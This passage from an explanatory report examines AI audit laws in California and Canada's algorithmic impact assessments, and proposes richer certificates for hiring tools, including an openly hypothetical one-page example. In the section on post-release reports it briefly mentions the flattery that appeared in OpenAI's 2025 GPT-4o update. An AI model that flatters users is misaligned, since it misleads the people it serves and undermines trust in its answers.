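The second law, AB 1405, will apply to many more auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state, according to the signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, auditors must pay a fee and describe their services, procedures and standards. They do not have to pass a test, and the public register must state that California does not endorse them.

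The independence rules deal with several obvious conflicts of interest. Auditors may not examine a system they helped to build or a company in which they have a financial interest. Nobody may work on an audit of something they were responsible for at the company within the past 12 months. Auditors also may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An early version of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the signed law does not. An auditor who hopes to be hired next month therefore still has a reason to be lenient. (Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.)

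An audit is covered if it examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor might therefore check that a company tests its hiring tool for bias and acts on the results, without measuring the tool's selection rates. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a good result would mainly be evidence about the company rather than the tool.

The report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important evidence they could not obtain. This is more than many of New York's published audits contained. But the auditor gives the report to the company, which does not have to publish it. Outsiders found the flaws in New York's audits by reading them, which may not be possible in California.

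According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the AI developer Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that developers of advanced AI be required to engage independent evaluators, who would publish reviews of the developers' own reports on catastrophic risks. The proposal would not cover an ordinary hiring tool.

### Does an assessment protect a company in court?

Under SB 813 as signed, an assessment gives a company no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company can cite the audit as evidence that it was careful, and the plaintiff can reply that the auditor never examined the problem that caused the harm.

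The original bill would have given companies much more legal protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described it as giving "civil immunity" to developers whose systems a private body had certified. The legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a weaker protection, a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. An injured person could have overcome that presumption only with evidence that the developer had been careless. The company often holds that evidence, so many injured people might have been unable to sue successfully.

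The Californian presumption would have resembled the one that European harmonised standards create, which concerns whether a system meets the requirements of the AI Act. Regulators who dispute the European presumption can demand the company's documents. But the Californian one would have applied to lawsuits over injuries and damaged property, and the individuals who bring such lawsuits usually have far less information than regulators.

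The signed law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Its clause on lawsuits can have little initial effect because it applies only to audits that follow an identified standard, and the agency must first hold working groups to help identify such standards.

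## What could a certificate contain besides scores?

From 2029, auditors covered by California's AB 1405 will have to report what they did not assess, but only to the company that hired them. Most proposals for better certificates go further and would make such limits public, add evidence other than scores, and state the conditions that end an approval. Each proposal would help with some of the harms that scores miss but do little about others.

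### Better measurement

The cheapest improvement is to report how uncertain a score is. Take a hypothetical hiring tool that recommends 30% of women and 36% of men, an impact ratio of 0.83. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two selection rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of applicants, a standard approximation gives the 95% range as

$$IR \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-s_1}{n_1 s_1}+\frac{1-s_2}{n_2 s_2}}\right)$$

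| Applicants | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 women, 100 men | 0.83 | 0.56 to 1.24 |
| 1,000 women, 1,000 men | 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.94 |
| 10,000 women, 10,000 men | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.87 |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule in every row, but only the largest sample makes a true ratio below 0.8 unlikely. An auditor who splits applicants by job, and then by race and sex, will find disparities that don't show up in the total, but the ranges will widen because each group is smaller, until many are useless.

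NIST suggested further additions in its voluntary risk framework of 2023. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for the campaign group EPIC, lists dozens of them. They include the metrics developers considered but did not use, the risks they chose not to measure and why, and the differences between the test and real use. A record of unused metrics, if kept honestly, would expose an assessor who tried ten fairness measures and reported only the best one. The list is advice, and it offers no evidence that companies that follow it do less harm.

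NIST also recommends checking construct validity. In Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and colleagues give an example of what can happen without such a check. NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990 with a mirror that was wrong by just over two microns. The mirror had passed its tests because the testing instruments were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check. Obermeyer and colleagues made that kind of check on the health-care algorithm when they compared its scores with a separate measure of illness.

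Better measurement of this kind addresses unmeasured harms. It does nothing for someone who wants a reason for a rejection.

### Separate scores that expire

Gasser and colleagues also want certifiers to stop merging metrics into one score. A certificate for a hiring tool would report separately how well the tool identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects people from different groups at equal rates, and whether its results hold for applicants from other places or periods. This would keep a good result for sex from hiding a bad one for race, which could happen with the Fairness Score of 2022.

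A buyer still has to choose a tool, and may do so by averaging the figures. A scheme could prevent this by setting a minimum for each metric, but it would then reject more good tools. If a good tool has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, its chance of passing all five is $0.95^5$, or about 77%.

Gasser and colleagues also propose a sunset clause, under which a metric would lapse unless independent reviewers show that it still tracks what it should. New York already makes employers repeat their bias audits every year, but an auditor can apply the same flawed metric each time. They also point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which asks for a plan of future changes to AI medical devices, including how the changes will be validated.

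Sunset clauses would help with scores that companies have learned to game. The essay bases its case for them on how earlier benchmarks failed and cites no trial of the clauses themselves. Reviewers could renew a bad metric out of habit or retire a good one just as it starts to embarrass the industry. Each replacement also makes it harder to compare this year's tools with last year's.

### Canada's impact assessments

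Since 2019, a Canadian directive has required federal departments to carry out something broader than a bias audit: an assessment of the effects of software that makes or supports decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the questionnaire they use. A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how it reduces risk, worth up to 77. The result is one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and then publishes the result.

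The questions cover rights, dignity, health and whether a decision can be reversed, so they reach harms that selection rates miss. But the scoring turns the answers back into a number, and some of the arithmetic is odd:

- Questions about impact are worth at most 52 points. The worst possible answers to all of them contribute 31% of the total, which on its own would be only a "moderate" impact.
- A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk gets 15% off its risk score. A score of 90 points, or 53%, then falls to 45%, and the impact drops from "high" to "moderate".
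- Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 points for reducing risk. A department that consults nobody can still earn 87% of the points and get the discount.
- If officials don't know an answer, they must choose the option with the lowest score. A team that never looked into a risk can therefore get the same score as a team that looked and found none.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares one of these assessments with what visa applicants wrote online. The assessment covers software that sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and approves the eligibility of some of them. Officers make every refusal, without seeing the software's analysis. The immigration department rated the software's overall impact as "moderate" and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions called for a long answer.

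The researchers collected posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. About 5% of them, or some 160 posts, clearly concerned these visas. One user described a friend who wanted a layover of about four hours in Canada. The friend reported having C$1,500, and an officer refused the visa because his finances were "insufficient". The user asked, "Is this not enough?" Others watched the official waiting time rise from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would count against them later.

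These posts don't show that the software caused any delay or refusal, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to post. But they suggest questions the assessment could have covered. If software speeds up the simple cases, the department should know whether other applicants wait longer, and what nationalities those applicants are. It could count this from its own records. The unclear refusal is a different kind of problem, because even if refusal letters were good on average, this traveller still wouldn't know how much money he needed.

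The published assessments have also been useful to an immigration lawyer, who uses them to find out which systems affect his clients, according to a report carried by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported in 2021 that departments had submitted only one, which came from the Treasury Board itself. By 2024 the number published was 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. Deshaies, an official whose team advises departments, conceded in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* that the quality of the assessments varies, but thought it had improved over five years. He suggested that departments tend to do better when they consult his team, which they aren't required to do.

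### Hearing from the people affected

The researchers found the Reddit posts because they happened to be public, but a certifier could ask for such testimony directly. ICLR Blogposts' essay on audits as theatre proposes "participatory model cards", in which engineers, outside experts and affected people together describe a system's purpose, data and known faults. Winters and Fergusson's list includes a more modest version, in which affected communities help choose the metrics.

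Testimony is most useful for finding harms that nobody had listed. It is a poor way to learn how common those harms are, and the organisation usually chooses whom to hear from. Das and colleagues mention consultations about the visa software with academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers. Lawyers know a lot about refusals but less about applicants who cannot afford a lawyer.

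People can also object and be overruled, as Amsterdam's Participation Council was over the city's welfare model. A certificate can record the objection next to the reply so that readers can see when the reply addresses a different point, though it can't make anyone agree with the objection.

### Who can stop the system

The council's objection raised the question of whether a system should exist at all, which is the first question in the "power test" that Ragnedda and Ruiu propose. The test also covers who chose the system's objective and who controls the data, the model and the contracts. A city may have the authority to end a project but find that the vendor holds the records it needs to keep paying benefits. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore recommend that public contracts guarantee access to change logs, incident reports and independent testing, and state whether the city can switch vendors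 or shut the system down without losing essential data.

The test also covers who gets the savings and who does the extra work. Suppose a system saves a benefits office ten minutes on each of 10,000 cases, or about 1,700 hours. If 2,000 people each spend two hours correcting its mistakes, they lose 4,000 hours, which the office's efficiency figures would not include.

Ragnedda and Ruiu base their case for the test on known failures and have not tried it out. It could fail if a company builds the system first and writes the justification afterwards. A dated record from before the contract was signed would be harder to fake. The test also does not settle who should make the final decision. ICLR Blogposts argues that affected communities should be able to refuse a system, but applicants, recipients and taxpayers may disagree about it, and someone would have to decide who speaks for the community.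 Ragnedda and Ruiu leave the decision with legislators, courts and the public, which seems more workable, although those bodies have often allowed such systems.

### Reasons, appeal and remedy

A right to reasons and an appeal addresses procedural harms. The traveller with C$1,500 did receive a reason, so the right does little unless someone defines an adequate reason. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive did not make clear what counted as a "meaningful explanation". A rule could require each refusal to name the fact that decided the case and the evidence that could change the result. Some applicants would then aim for the stated amount, but honest applicants would know what to prove.

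Appeals favour people with time, money and confidence. They also deal with one decision at a time, so they can't replace selection rates. A Black applicant rejected by a biased tool sees only their own rejection, and even a hundred such applicants may never discover the pattern.

### Reports after release

People can find such patterns by collecting complaints. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every time staff overrule the software, and use these records to fix problems. The government amended the directive in June 2025 after the review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The EU's AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems.

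Incident reports can reveal faults that appear only in use, like the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, but a low count is hard to interpret. Twelve complaints from 60,000 applicants could mean the tool works well, or that few of them knew a tool was involved. If a company can lose its certificate over a high count, it also has a reason to make complaining difficult. A regulator can check the complaint process by filing test complaints, as New York's Comptroller did, and can survey a random sample of applicants instead of waiting for them to write.

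### The paperwork objection

Defenders of measurement can reasonably object that written accounts are harder than ratios to compare or check, so the vendor with the best writer may win. A consultant can also copy an account from one client to the next. Written accounts cost money to produce, and four of the 14 experts whom Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed did not want certification to put small companies at a disadvantage.

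*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for this objection. It examines the full register of 409 government AI systems that Canada published in November 2025. The entries describe what each system does and who built it, but largely leave out the judgement, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to run it. The researchers call the result "visibility without contestability", because citizens can learn that a system exists but not how to challenge what it does.

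In Europe, many companies may not know how to write a good assessment. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with providers, users and experts in five countries. None of the providers or users assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mostly at data protection, technical faults and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Nobody working on education systems mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. The interviews ended in early 2025, before the duty to assess these rights applied, so they don't show how the duty works in practice. But a company used to data-protection assessments could easily reuse its old answers in the new assessment. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent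 bodies with enough money and expertise.

The Canadian questionnaire is weaker evidence against written assessment than it first appears, because most of its questions have fixed answers and several of its faults come from adding up points. Only its long answers give an outsider something to dispute. For example, the immigration department explained that its software can approve applications but never refuse them, and a critic can reply that being left in the slower queue also affects applicants.

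Written statements are easier to check if they are specific enough to be wrong. An inspector can't test "We respect applicants' dignity", but can test "Every rejected applicant can get a reply from a named member of staff within ten working days" by applying, being rejected and asking for a reply. A scheme could also have two assessors judge the same evidence independently, and publish how often such pairs disagree. If they disagree half the time, the defenders of measurement are right about that part of the certificate.

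### A one-page certificate

The certificate below is for an invented tool that scores job applicants on timed online games. Its figures are hypothetical. The full tables would go in a public annex.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 4.1 at its standard cut-off, for 60 positions at 12 employers. The employers' final decisions are outside the scope. |
| Data | 30,000 real applications over 12 months. Race is unknown for 12,000, of whom the tool recommended 55%. |
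| Pooled scores | Black applicants compared with white: 0.90 (range 0.87 to 0.93). Women compared with men: 0.97 (range 0.95 to 0.99). |
| Scores by position, Black applicants | 22 positions: no significant ratio below 0.8. Three positions: significant ratio below 0.8, **not certified**. 35 positions: too few applicants to test, **not certified**. |
| Groups not tested | Age, disability and religion. Black women, in most positions. |
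| Harms not tested | Whether rejected applicants could have done the job. Whether several employers reject the same people. |
| Purpose and control | The vendor chose games over structured interviews because of cost. Each employer's head of recruitment can switch the tool off the same day. |
| Objections | 31 received: 18 about missing reasons, eight about timed games and disability, five about using games at all. The vendor added an untimed version and rejected the last five. |
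| Appeal | Reasons and human review within ten working days, and a chance to replay the games. 240 people asked, 200 got an answer in time, and 36 results changed. |
| Withdrawal | Expires after 12 months, or when the model or cut-off changes. Suspended for any position that develops a significant ratio below 0.8. Withdrawn if the vendor withholds records or advertises a score without its scope. |

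The certificate covers only 22 of the 60 positions. This follows a suggestion from ICLR Blogposts that approval should apply to a stated context rather than to the tool everywhere. Buyers can also act on the entry on objections. For example, an employer with many disabled applicants could ask how many people have used the untimed version.

The page has its own weaknesses. The vendor could dismiss the five objections to games as a misunderstanding. An employer's recruiters could spend only thirty seconds reviewing each appeal, and the page would still show 200 timely answers. The auditor would have to read a sample of the appeals to detect this.

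### What it would have caught at pymetrics

This certificate would probably have shown no problems when pymetrics first released a model, because the only results came from the company's own test on past players. The auditor could at most have repeated the 2020 warning that those players might differ from real applicants. The company's brochure left that warning out, and the rule against advertising a score without its scope is meant for such cases.

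The first renewal would have been much more informative, because an auditor with a year of real applications could have begun to find the positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. The auditor would have listed the many positions with too few applicants to test as untested, instead of including them in a good average. The auditor would have needed to choose the statistical rule in advance, because the number of flagged positions depends heavily on the correction for false alarms, and the vendor and its critics would each have preferred a different count.

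Complaints would have done little to reveal these positions, since no applicant could see anyone else's result. The appeal might have helped individuals by letting them replay the games. Because pymetrics reused game results, this could have stopped one poor performance from counting against someone at several employers.

The certificate would most likely have missed the people whom the software rejected everywhere they applied. The invented version lists this as an untested harm only because Bommasani and colleagues have since described it, and an auditor in 2019 might not have thought of it. The researchers found that 42 of the company's models screened applicants for more than one employer. If each certificate had stated how many other employers used the same model, which requires no statistics, a reader could have worked out earlier that an applicant rejected by one employer might also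 be rejected by the others.

The page also would not have shown whether the games identify good workers, but employers would have learned from it that nobody had checked this among the people they turned away. Suspending the certificate for a position would have come too late for people who had already applied. To remedy that, the employer would have had to go back and have someone read the rejected applications.
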